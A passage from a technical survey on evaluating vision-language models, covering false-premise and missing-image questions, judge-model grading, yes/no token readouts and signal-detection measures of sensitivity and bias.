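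Qwen3.5-Plus, which came first in the test, may have had an advantage because it also chose the object pairs. Every spatial question has a false premise, so a model could get a perfect score on these questions by rejecting them all.

### Counting the true premises that a model rejects

*JBA*, a dataset that Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, built from photographs in the Visual Genome collection, includes true premises as well. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, finds a fact of a given type in a photograph and writes a short caption around it. A language model, Qwen3-32B, then writes a question that states the fact in passing and asks about something else. For a false-premise question, it replaces the fact with one that contradicts the image. The premises fall into three types with thirteen subtypes:

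- Perceptual: whether something exists, its visual attributes, number or state, written text, and the meaning of symbols
- Cognitive: spatial relations, interactions, parts and wholes, emotions, and the kind of scene
- Reasoning: logical relations and common sense.

The paper doesn't report how many false premises each model accepted. It gives the precision of the models' verdicts, meaning the share of their "false premise" verdicts that were correct, and likewise for "true premise". It also gives a figure called False Premise Coverage, whose formula and description disagree. If that figure is overall accuracy, the results for all five models imply that half the questions have a false premise, which suggests that this reading is right. With accuracy A and a precision of p for "false premise" verdicts, the share of false premises a model catches is then r = p(2A − 1)/(2p − 1), and the share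 of true premises it wrongly rejects is r(1 − p)/p. That gives these results, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy | False premises accepted | True premises rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.4 | 69 | 7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65.9 | 49 | 19 |
| InternVL3-8B | 72.0 | 46 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9 | 36 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after JBA training | 79.5 | 30 | 11 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted far fewer false premises than LLaVA-OneVision, but it also rejected nearly three times as many true ones. A test with only false premises would have missed those wrong rejections and made LLaVA-1.5-7B look much better than it was.

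The last row shows the effect of JBA-GRPO, a training method from Li, Fang and colleagues. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples that check the premise before answering. Then they used reinforcement learning, scoring each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same question. They rewarded answers for following the format, being correct, and giving reasoning that another language model judged coherent and supportive of the conclusion. The trained model caught more false premises without rejecting more true ones. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from learning patterns in the question wording, because the same pipeline produced the training and test questions.

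All five models were most accurate on the reasoning premises. Before the training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 84.3% of those questions right, compared with 77.7% for perceptual premises and 71.2% for cognitive ones. A claim that contradicts common sense may be recognizable as false even without the photograph. Running the same questions without images would show how much this raises accuracy.

Another way to include true premises is to ask the same question about a photograph before and after an object is edited out, as BEAF does. Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, did this with questions that presuppose the object, and checked the answers by hand. On 120 such pairs, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B answered 66.8% correctly. This model sends each word through a few of its many subnetworks, and a simple classifier used that routing to predict whether the object was absent,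 with 98.5% accuracy on a larger set of pairs. Whenever the classifier predicted an absence, Guo and colleagues had the model check for the object and answer again, which raised its accuracy to 89.0%. Half the images contained the object, so that figure also reflects any true premises the model wrongly rejected. The classifier's accuracy is less convincing as evidence that the model had detected the absence, because every image without the object had been edited and the classifier may have relied partly on signs of editing.

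### When the premise is false and the answer is still yes

A photograph of a modern bus could be paired with the question "Is this a bus, given that it was built in 1850?" The remark about 1850 is false, but the answer is still yes. A good response might correct the date, but refusing to answer would be a mistake.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MMOOC*, tested 18 models on questions like this. Their instructions for generating the yes/no items call for two questions per image, both with a false or unsupported premise, one with the answer yes and the other with the answer no. A model that always said yes would therefore get about half of them right, and so would one that took every false premise as a reason to say no. MMOOC also has questions whose false premise leaves nothing to answer, such as what a nonexistent dog is holding. These are the results for some of the models on both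 kinds, in per cent:

| Model | Answerable, yes/no: correct | Unanswerable, yes/no: rejected | Answerable, open-ended: correct | Unanswerable, open-ended: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 48 | 86 | 86 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 88 | 8 | 68 | 30 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86 | 58 | 74 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82 | 60 | 22 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 | 12 | 64 | 10 |
| o1 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 46 |
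| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56 | 2 | 28 | 6 |

Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B did almost equally well on the answerable yes/no questions, but the smaller model almost never rejected an unanswerable one. Its high score on the answerable questions might reflect a tendency to ignore premises, which is harmless when the premise doesn't affect the answer. Question format also matters, since Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 86% of the unanswerable open-ended questions but only 48% of the yes/no ones. Nearly all the percentages are even numbers, as they would be with 50 questions per cell. The margin of error would then be more than 10 points for most of them, so small differences mean little.

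When Zhu and colleagues added an instruction to refuse unanswerable questions, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected more of them but did worse on the answerable ones. A test with only unanswerable questions would have shown only the improvement.

### Questions about an image that isn't there

The most extreme false premise is that the model has been given an image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", sent to models without any image. A response counts as a mirage if it describes the missing image without expressing doubt. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all of them did this more than 60% of the time on average.

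Some answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate reading "BYR 3342". When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The rate depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The companies' own chat applications reported the missing image more often than the same models did through the programming interface, but this difference disappeared when the prompt included the words "Number of attachments: 1". The higher rates with those words therefore measure how models respond when the prompt falsely indicates that an image is attached.

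Later studies found similar behavior with other models and questions. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, measured mirage rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models, using a set that includes unrelated and blank images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports rates of 45% to 88% across ten base models given a blank or wrong image. Training the models to decline reduced the rates to 3% to 18%, but the trained models also declined some questions about valid images.

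Zhu and colleagues ran some newer models on MMOOC's unanswerable questions without the images, and refusal rates varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4% of the questions, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 62% and Gemma-4-26B refused 92%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Phantom-0 results, because the MMOOC questions had no answer even with the image, and their wording alone may have prompted some refusals.

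A model that invents an image it was never given can still answer correctly. When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images from six standard benchmarks, four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. Anyone building a test should therefore also run it without images, to see how many questions models can answer from the text alone.

### Scoring the answers with another model

A judge model can recognize a rejection in any wording, which NOPE's word matching couldn't, but the results then depend on the judge's instructions. For Phantom-0, GPT-5 checked whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Any response that did neither counted as a mirage, even a general explanation that described no image. A detailed invented description could go uncounted if it contained one hedge.

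Answers that both reject and accept the premise are the hardest to grade. Seed-2.0-Lite often said that the object wasn't there and then gave a position for something similar, or for where the object would be. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini regrade the answers under the same rules, Seed-2.0-Lite's score on presupposed lookalikes fell from 68.6% to 54.3%, and it dropped from second place to fourth. Neither judge is clearly wrong. An answer like "That's a newspaper, not a magazine, and it's in the lower half" probably tells the user what they wanted to know, so such answers need their own category.

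A human check of the judge has to include enough answers to the questions that matter. Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-Flash's judgments with a person's on 200 answers and found 95.5% agreement. On the presupposed lookalikes, agreement was 92%, but with only 50 answers, that is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 81% to 97%. Zhu and colleagues checked 2,000 responses and found 96.8% agreement on whether the model had refused but 89.3% on whether its reasoning was sound, so the decision to refuse is the safer result to report.

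Even a good judge distorts low acceptance rates. Suppose it correctly flags 95% of the answers that accept a false premise, but also flags 5% of the answers that properly reject one. If the true acceptance rate is 10%, the measured rate will be 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%. The correction is to subtract the judge's false-positive rate from the measured rate, then divide by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, which gives (14 − 5)/(95 − 5) = 10%. Both of the judge's rates have to come from answers that people have labeled.

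### Reporting both kinds of error

The main figure to report is the premise acceptance rate, the share of false-premise questions that the model answers as if the premise were true. An evaluation should also report the wrong rejection rate, the share of true-premise questions where the model denies the premise or refuses to answer because of it. For a fair comparison, both sets should use the same wordings, with images that contain the object in the true-premise set and lack it in the false-premise set, and the judge should classify each answer without knowing which set it came from. The evaluation should separately count answers that correct the premise and then help anyway. It should also separately count questions like the one about the bus, where the main answer's correctness is what matters.

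It also helps to ask directly whether each absent object is there. If a model says no but still answers a separate question as though the object were present, the problem is probably not its perception. If it treats the object as present in both answers, it may have mistaken something else for the object.

How much each error matters depends on how often users' premises are false. If 50 of 1,000 questions had a false premise, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at the rates calculated above, would correctly reject about 32 of them and wrongly reject about 114 of the other 950. Nearly four out of five of its rejections would be mistakes, even though it detects most false premises.

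## Reading yes or no off the model's output

Evaluators usually don't need a judge model to score answers to yes-or-no questions. They can search the generated text for the words "yes" and "no", or compare the scores the model gives those words as the start of its answer. A small mistake in either method can make a model that leans towards no appear to have a strong yes-bias.

### Searching the text

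LLaVA's script for scoring POPE, *eval pope*, keeps the first sentence of each reply and splits it into words. It counts the reply as no if any of those words is "No", "no" or "not", and as yes otherwise. This works for a reply like "No, there is no dog in the image", but it also counts an empty reply, "I cannot tell" and "There isn't one" as yes, and "I am not sure" as no. Because the script is case-sensitive, it would also count "NO" as yes. A model might give that reply if tested with the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, which adds "Please answer YES or NO without an explanation" to each POPE question.

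Counting every reply that isn't recognized as a no as a yes is especially risky when a model produces nonsense. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) tested six models on 500 POPE questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 333 of them by repeating a meaningless token, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so for 141, but the LLaVA models never did. Zhang excluded these replies from the accuracy figures. LLaVA's script would have counted all 333 as yes, giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B a yes-rate of at least 66.6%, although Hong and Quan measured less than 39% for the same model.

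*ESC* (2026), a paper on getting models to correct their own answers, uses a more careful parser for POPE. It checks whether the reply starts with yes or no, then looks for phrases like "there is no" or "cannot see", then takes the first "yes" or "no" anywhere in the text. If all three steps fail, it marks the reply "unknown".

The order of such checks can itself create bias. *AMEL* (2026), a study of yes/no judgments by language models, first used a parser with 12 patterns for no and 10 for yes. It always checked for no first, so it classified many hedged replies as no. A new parser used equivalent patterns for both sides and chose the side with more matches. This changed 1,643 replies from no to yes and 366 from no to neither.

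### Why one word has several tokens

To compare scores, an evaluator has to know which vocabulary entries stand for yes and no. These entries are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word with its own number. Capital and lower-case versions of a word have different tokens, and many vocabularies also store the space before a word as part of the token. The vocabulary of LLaVA-1.5 therefore has eight tokens for the two answers:

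| | Lower case | Capital | Space, lower case | Space, capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3582 | 8241 | 4874 | 3869 |
| No | 1217 | 3782 | 694 | 1939 |

The text before the answer affects which form the model produces. LLaVA-1.5's prompt ends with a label and a colon that mark the start of the model's turn. A word after a colon normally has a space before it, so the model answers with a form that includes the space.

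In October 2026, Jayakumar and Thilak showed how much the choice of tokens can matter. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B all 9,000 POPE questions with greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. The model answered with the capitalized, space-prefixed "Yes" 3,893 times and the matching "No" 5,107 times, and never used the other six forms.

They then read the same answers in two ways. The eight-token readout compares the highest score among the four yes forms with the highest among the four no forms, which gives the answer the model actually produced. The two-token readout compares only tokens 3582 and 1217, the lower-case forms without a space. These are the results on the adversarial split:

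| | Model said yes | Model said no, read as no | Model said no, read as yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 1,174 | 62 | 264 |
| Object absent | 182 | 658 | 660 |

The two-token readout changed 924 of the 1,644 noes to yeses and left all 1,356 yeses unchanged. This raised the yes-rate from 45.2% to 76.0% (2,280 of 3,000). Of the changed answers, 264 were about present objects, which raised the hit rate from 78.3% to 95.9%, and 660 were about absent objects, which raised the false-alarm rate from 12.1% to 56.1%.

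F1, which ignores correct noes, is twice the hits divided by the sum of twice the hits, the false alarms and the misses:

- Eight tokens: 2 × 1,174 / (2 × 1,174 + 182 + 326) = 2,348 / 2,856 = 0.822
- Two tokens: 2 × 1,438 / (2 × 1,438 + 842 + 62) = 2,876 / 3,780 = 0.761

The F1 score fell by 6.1 points even though the model's answers were exactly the same.

The two-token readout flipped noes more often when the object was present. It flipped about 81% of those noes on all three splits. For absent objects, it flipped 50% of the noes on the adversarial split, 41% on the popular split and 31% on the random split. The scores of the unused tokens therefore seem to reflect, to some extent, whether the model leans toward yes or no, but Jayakumar and Thilak recorded only which of the two scores was higher, so they couldn't measure how closely.

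This makes the error easy to mistake for a real finding. In the model's actual answers, the false-alarm rate is 9 points higher on the adversarial split than on the random one. With the two-token readout, the difference is 23 points, which would greatly exaggerate how much plausible objects mislead the model.

### Other models and other prompts

Jayakumar and Thilak repeated the audit on four more models. They also tried looking up the yes and no tokens in each model's own vocabulary, and searching the generated text. These are the F1 scores on the adversarial split, in per cent:

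| Model | LLaVA-1.5's two tokens | LLaVA-1.5's eight tokens | Model's own tokens | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 66.7 | 0.0 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 70.7 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 66.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-LLaMA2-7B | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.7 | 0.0 | 84.6 | 84.6 |

LLaVA-1.5's token IDs for yes and no don't have those meanings in LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and Qwen2-VL, which use different vocabularies. With the eight tokens, every answer came out as no, giving an F1 score of zero, and with the two tokens, almost every answer came out as yes. Using each model's own tokens for yes and no gave scores between 80% and 92% on all three splits.

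Text search failed only for InstructBLIP, where it read every answer as yes. The recovered text didn't begin with the model's answer, so the script found its first "yes" or "no" in the wrong place. On a balanced test, an F1 score of exactly 66.7% is a useful warning sign, because reading every answer as yes produces that score.

Prompt format can change the yes-rate even when the readout is correct. On 500 adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered yes 54.6% of the time with LLaVA-1.5's format and 41.4% with its own. The reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly answered yes to 18% of the questions whose answer was no with LLaVA-1.5's format and 4% with its own, but F1 changed by only one point. The format changed the model's actual answers here, so a yes-rate means little unless the prompt format is also reported.

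The audit's main result comes from one model in 4-bit form, and the 6.1-point difference might be larger or smaller at full precision. Jayakumar and Thilak also looked at six papers on reducing hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The papers' adversarial F1 scores for the unmodified model range from 73.5% to 82.1%, and five of the six report improvements smaller than 6.1 points. But none states how it read the answers, and Jayakumar and Thilak couldn't confirm that any had used the two-token readout, so the audit doesn't refute these improvements. A comparison within one paper is still informative if both scores come from the same readout.

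### When the first token isn't an answer

Comparing a model's scores for "yes" and "no" always gives one of those two answers, even if the model would have written "I'm sorry". *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores often didn't match the answers language models wrote to multiple-choice questions, especially where refusals were likely.

One way to detect this is to check how much of the first token's probability goes to any form of yes or no. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) call this share the answer mass in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*. They asked eleven open models whether a face expressed each of 40 emotions. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, MiMo-VL-7B-RL and Qwen3.5-9B, the answer mass was less than one part in a million. These models tend to start with reasoning, and turning reasoning off didn't reliably stop them. When Hallmen and colleagues started each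 reply with "Answer:", the average answer mass was about 80% or more for every model.

A high answer mass doesn't guarantee a good measurement. Gemma-3-4B had an answer mass of 96.5% without the added word, yet its ratings agreed much better with human experts with it. For a reasoning model, the prefix also forces an answer before any reasoning, and that answer may differ from the one a user would get.

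Hallmen and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the forms of each answer, such as "Yes" and "yes", whereas Jayakumar and Thilak compared only the highest-scoring form of each. Suppose a model gives 30% to "Yes", 15% to "yes" and 40% to "No". Under greedy decoding it will write "No", although the yes forms total 45%. Comparing the highest scores therefore reproduces the model's answer, while the totals are better for estimating its probability of yes. The difference between the logarithms of the two totals gives the yes/no margin.

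### Answers after long reasoning

A reasoning model may write both "yes" and "no" several times before it settles on an answer, so the evaluator has to decide which part of the output to grade. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) instructs models to put their reasoning between tags and then give the final answer as a boxed 1 for yes or 0 for no. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests language models, grades only the text after the last closing reasoning tag. If the model reaches the length limit before closing its reasoning, the reply counts as an abstention.

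Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, applied five extraction rules to five language models on a multiple-choice test and found that the ranking of the models depended on the rule. They also gave each model its own reasoning back, followed by "Answer:", and had it state the answer again, which raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best rule for each model. This method requires a second call to the model, and the new answer can contradict the one in the original reply.

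None of these rules can recover an answer the model never reached. In *You Only Think Once*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) count unfinished replies as wrong. Qwen3.5-2B scored 40.1% with reasoning and 44.2% without on the math benchmark MathVision. Tan and colleagues attribute drops like this mainly to reasoning that loops or runs out of space, since finished reasoning was usually accurate. In *DynaPix* (2026), a test of predicting what happens next in a video, one reasoning model gave a readable answer to only 66.4% of the questions.

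Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, avoided the problem by turning reasoning off for all ten models they tested, so their main results describe models that answer without reasoning. That choice could greatly affect results on negative questions, since reasoning lowered scores by about 20 points when Wang and colleagues asked questions that assumed an absent lookalike was present.

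An unfinished reply can also look like an answer. Hallmen and colleagues warn that a model may run out of space while repeating the options in the prompt, leaving a word the parser accepts as an answer. In a yes/no test, reasoning that repeats the instruction "answer yes or no" would count as a yes if the parser takes the first match. To detect this, Hallmen and colleagues compare accuracy on replies that name exactly one option with accuracy on all replies. A large gap suggests the parser is picking up words that aren't answers.

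### Refusals and unreadable replies

Some current models often give replies that a parser can't read. *WorldPhy* (2026) collected 600 replies from each model in a test of yes/no judgments about physical plausibility. Its parser could read all of Qwen3.6-27B's replies, but only 75% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 13% of Qwen3.8-27B's. Its accuracy figure counts every unreadable reply as wrong. Its F1 score in effect treats every unreadable reply as a no, because the reply counts as a miss if the right answer was yes and is ignored if the right answer was no.

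Scoring of "cannot tell" answers also varies, even within one benchmark. On HallusionBench, a judge model can mark an answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. *Revisit What You See* (2025) gives no credit for uncertain answers to questions that depend on the image. But as *ESC* explains, HallusionBench accepts uncertainty on some questions when the model gets no image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* replaces the judge with a fixed rule, which labels a reply unclear if the reply matches a list of ways to decline, or if it contains both "yes" and "no" or neither. A judge model can classify the same reply differently.

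Leaving out unreadable replies is neutral only if they would have been right as often as the others. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a study of language models that simulate survey respondents, reports its results both without the invalid replies and with all of them counted as failures. The same approach works for false alarms. If a model answers 1,000 negative questions with 100 yeses, 840 noes and 60 unreadable replies, its false-alarm rate is 10.6% without the unreadable replies, but it could be anywhere from 10% to 16% depending on how many of them would have been yeses.

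Refusals and "cannot tell" answers need their own categories. When the object is absent, "I can't tell" is neither a false alarm nor a correct no. It may be the best answer if something blocks the view.

### What to log and report

Before the full run, it helps to try about 100 questions with the exact prompt and check that every first token is on the list of yes and no forms. If the model reasons first, the place to check is the start of its final answer. It also helps to read some replies in each category, especially those the parser labels yes.

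For every question, log:

- the full prompt, including the chat format and any words added at the start of the reply
- the complete reply, and the number and text of the first answer token
- the highest score and total probability for the yes forms and for the no forms, if the model provides them
- whether the reply was yes, no, undecided, a refusal, unreadable or unfinished.

In the results, report:

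- the model version, numerical precision, decoding settings and length limit, and whether reasoning was on
- the exact extraction rule, preferably as code
- the number of replies in each category, separately for questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no
- the hit rate and false-alarm rate without the unreadable and unfinished replies, along with the range that those replies allow
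- the record for each question, so that others can apply a different rule.

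## Separating a lean towards yes from a failure to see

A stricter threshold might be all that's needed for a model that can tell whether an object is there but says yes on weak evidence. It wouldn't help much if the model can't tell whether the object is there. Separating the two cases requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and the scores that papers usually report combine these rates in ways that hide the difference.

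### Why F1 rewards saying yes

On a test where half the correct answers are yes and half are no, a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F give an F1 score of 2H/(1 + H + F). A program that ignores the image and answers yes to a random share q of the questions has H = F = q, so its F1 is 2q/(1 + 2q). That is 50% if it answers yes half the time and 66.7% if it always does.

A lean can also raise the F1 of a model that does use the image. F1 is twice the number of hits divided by the sum of yes answers and yes-questions. Changing a no to a yes adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the object is there. On average, this raises F1 if the probability that the object is there exceeds half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 82% would therefore gain by saying yes whenever that probability is above 41%, even when no is more likely to be correct.

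*H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) tested three open models on balanced questions about objects and their attributes. With randomly chosen negatives, mPLUG-Owl was more accurate on attributes (57.2%) than on objects (53.8%), but its F1 was higher on objects (67.2%) than on attributes (55.1%) because it said yes to 93% of the object questions and only 45% of the attribute questions.

### Scores that show the direction

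A model that always says yes scores 0% on negative questions, but a program that always says no would score 100%. Accuracy over all questions depends on the mix of yes and no answers. According to *NaturalBench* (2024), the right answer is yes three times as often as no in the yes/no questions of the benchmark MMStar, so always answering yes would score 75% there. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative questions, is 50% for any model that always gives the same answer.

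*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced two measures of whether a model leans towards yes or no. One is the yes-rate gap, the excess of yeses that Chan and colleagues also use to measure yes-bias. The other, the "false positive ratio", is the share of a model's wrong answers that are yeses, which is different from the false-alarm rate despite the name.

This table compares the scores on POPE's adversarial split for three programs that ignore the image and two real models, InstructBLIP in the 2023 POPE study and LLaVA-1.5-7B in the 2026 token audit. All but the last column are in per cent or percentage points:

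| | F1 | Accuracy on negative questions | Balanced accuracy | Yes-rate gap | False positive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 66.7 | 0.0 | 50.0 | +50.0 | 1.00 |
| InstructBLIP | 78.4 | 55.4 | 74.4 | +19.0 | 0.87 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82.2 | 87.9 | 83.1 | −4.8 | 0.36 |
| Coin flip | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Always no | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | −50.0 | 0.00 |

By F1, InstructBLIP is only four points behind LLaVA-1.5, although it has nearly four times as many false alarms.

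The yes-rate gap equals the error rate times (2 × false positive ratio − 1). A model with 10 wrong answers in 1,000, all of them yeses, has a false positive ratio of 1.00 but a yes-rate gap of only one percentage point, so the ratio alone can make a very accurate model look badly biased.

### What HallusionBench found

HallusionBench has 1,129 yes/no questions about 346 images, including charts, maps and optical illusions. Experts edited 181 of the images, for example by flipping them or changing the text in them, to create versions that call for different answers. Guan and colleagues tested 15 models, with GPT-4 judging the answers. These are some of the results. "All versions right" is the share of questions that a model answered correctly for every version of the image:

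| Model | Accuracy (%) | All versions right (%) | Yes-rate gap (points) | False positive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 65.3 | 28.8 | +5.8 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3 | 56.9 | 21.8 | +6.3 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.9 | 10.6 | +26 | 0.75 |
| InstructBLIP | 45.3 | 9.5 | −13 | 0.38 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 43.9 | 9.5 | +32 | 0.79 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 36.9 | 7.7 | −2 | 0.48 |
| Random answers | 46.0 | 15.6 | +8 | 0.57 |

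Guan and colleagues treat a ratio near 0.5 as ideal, but random answers scored 0.57, with a gap of 8 points. Both figures suggest that yes is the right answer to only about 42% of the questions. GPT-4V and Claude 3 therefore had about as little lean as random guessing. LLaVA-1.5 clearly leaned towards yes, as Guan and colleagues conclude, although they call its two values "low". If yes is the right answer to 42% of the questions, LLaVA-1.5's scores imply that it answered yes about two thirds of the time whether the right answer was yes or no, so it had a strong lean and practically no ability to tell the two kinds of question apart. Gemini Pro Vision had almost no lean but got only 37% of the answers right. InstructBLIP leaned towards no here, although it leaned strongly towards yes on POPE's adversarial split.

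Guan and colleagues also sort wrong answers by likely cause. If a model is right about the original image and gives the same answer for an edited one that calls for the opposite, they attribute the error to "language hallucination", meaning that the model relied on what it remembered. They attribute most other errors to misreading the image. But a model that always says yes would produce the same pattern when the original's answer is yes, and they would attribute its error to memory. Researchers therefore need to measure the lean towards yes before sorting errors this way.

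### Two bell curves and a threshold

Signal detection theory, long used to study human judgment, separates the ability to detect an object from the willingness to say yes. It assumes that every question gives the model some amount of evidence that the object is there. For a vision-language model, the yes/no margin can serve as the measure of this evidence. The amounts for present objects form one bell curve, and those for absent objects form another, usually centered on a lower value and partly overlapping the first. The model says yes whenever the evidence is above a threshold.

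Sensitivity, d' ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those centres. A negative c means the threshold is below the midpoint, so the model answers yes on relatively weak evidence.

Neither calculation needs the margins, only the counts of answers. It uses the function z, which converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets offer it as the inverse of the normal distribution. The steps are:

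1. Calculate the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.
2. Calculate z of each.
3. d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).
4. c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

For InstructBLIP, the hit rate of 0.933 gives a z of 1.50, and the false-alarm rate of 0.446 gives −0.14. So d' = 1.50 + 0.14 = 1.64, and c = −0.5 × (1.50 − 0.14) = −0.68, a clear lean towards yes. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rates of 0.783 and 0.121 give z values of 0.78 and −1.17, so d' is 1.95 and c is +0.19, a slight lean towards no. With 1,500 questions of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 0.11 for d' and 0.05 for c, or somewhat more because several questions share a photograph.

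Most of the gap between InstructBLIP's false-alarm rate and LLaVA-1.5's comes from InstructBLIP's lean towards yes. A model's false-alarm rate is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below −d'/2 − c. With its own sensitivity but LLaVA-1.5's criterion, InstructBLIP would have a false-alarm rate of about 16%, down from 45%. LLaVA-1.5's rate is 12%, so the difference in criterion accounts for about 29 of the 33 points between them. InstructBLIP's hit rate would also fall, from 93% to about 73%.

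If a rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite. The usual fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of questions before dividing. A model that answers yes to all 1,500 questions of each kind then has two rates of 1,500.5/1,501, which give a d' of 0 and a c of −3.40. With fewer questions, c would be closer to zero, so its exact value means little for a model that always gives the same answer. Applying the correction to every model keeps the comparison consistent.

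Wrong labels distort both d' and c. Neuhaus and Hein found errors in POPE's original labels. Because of those errors, a model that identified every object correctly would get a hit rate of 90.7% and a false-alarm rate of 2.2% on the adversarial split, leaving ambiguous objects aside. It would appear to have a d' of 3.3 and a c of +0.35. LLaVA-1.5's c of +0.19 is therefore weak evidence that the model leans towards no.

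### Comparing criteria across question sets

The criterion depends on the questions as well as the model, as the results that Jayakumar and Thilak report for LLaVA-1.5-7B on all three POPE splits make clear:

| Split | Hits of 1,500 | False alarms of 1,500 | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,191 | 43 | 2.72 | +0.54 |
| Popular | 1,191 | 112 | 2.26 | +0.31 |
| Adversarial | 1,174 | 182 | 1.95 | +0.19 |

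A fixed threshold explains the model's answers across the three splits. The yes-questions are the same in each split, and the model said yes to nearly the same number of them each time. As the absent objects become more plausible, they produce more evidence, which moves their bell curve closer to the one for present objects. The midpoint between the curves moves up too, so c falls as if the model had become more willing to say yes, although the threshold hasn't moved.

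d' depends on more than how well a model sees the image. If the model adds the same amount to every margin, only c changes. If it adds something only for objects that suit the scene, such as a refrigerator in a kitchen, plausible absent objects become harder to separate from present ones, and d' falls.

*CAST* and the token audit both report counts for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same questions from the popular split. The counts in *CAST* give a d' of 2.23 and a c of −0.21, and those in the token audit give 2.26 and +0.31. The model told present objects from absent ones about equally well in both, but its lean differed.

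*CAST* also reports that its method cut false alarms on this split from 274 to 120, which it describes as reducing yes-bias. Hits fell from 1,360 to 1,277. The new counts give a d' of 2.45 and a c of +0.18, so both sensitivity and the criterion changed. The same change in criterion without the gain in sensitivity would have left about 147 false alarms. Most of the reduction therefore came from answering yes less readily, but the model also got somewhat better at telling present from absent.

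### When the two curves have different widths

The formulas for d' and c assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may well be wrong for questions about objects. Present objects range from a bus that fills the photograph to a fork half hidden behind a plate, so their margins could vary more than those for absent objects.

Suppose the margins for present objects average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and those for absent objects average −2 with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 0, the hit rate is 84.1% and the false-alarm rate is 2.3%, so the formula gives a d' of 3.0. Lowering the threshold to −1 raises the rates to 93.3% and 15.9% and lowers d' to 2.5. The model would seem to see less well, although only its threshold has changed.

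To check the assumption, an evaluator can record the margins, calculate both rates at several thresholds, and plot z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate). Bell curves of equal width give a straight line with a slope of 1. In the example the slope is 0.5, which is the standard deviation for absent objects divided by the one for present objects. A curved line means at least one distribution isn't bell-shaped. If the margins aren't available, the evaluator can get several points for the plot by instructing the model to be more or less cautious, as long as the instructions don't also change how well it tells present objects from absent ones.

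When the slope is far from 1, a better measure of sensitivity is the AUROC, the area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen question whose answer is yes gets a higher margin than a randomly chosen question whose answer is no. A value of 0.5 means the margins don't separate the two kinds of question, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. If the present objects have margins of 3, 1 and 0.5 and the absent ones have margins of 2, −1 and −3, the present object has the higher margin in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Adding 2 to every margin changes one correct no to a yes but leaves the AUROC at 0.78.

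The AUROC therefore does not measure the lean, so it has to be reported alongside the hit and false-alarm rates. When the curves have equal width, d' is √2 times z(AUROC), so a d' of 1.95 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92.

### An example: are these the same animal?

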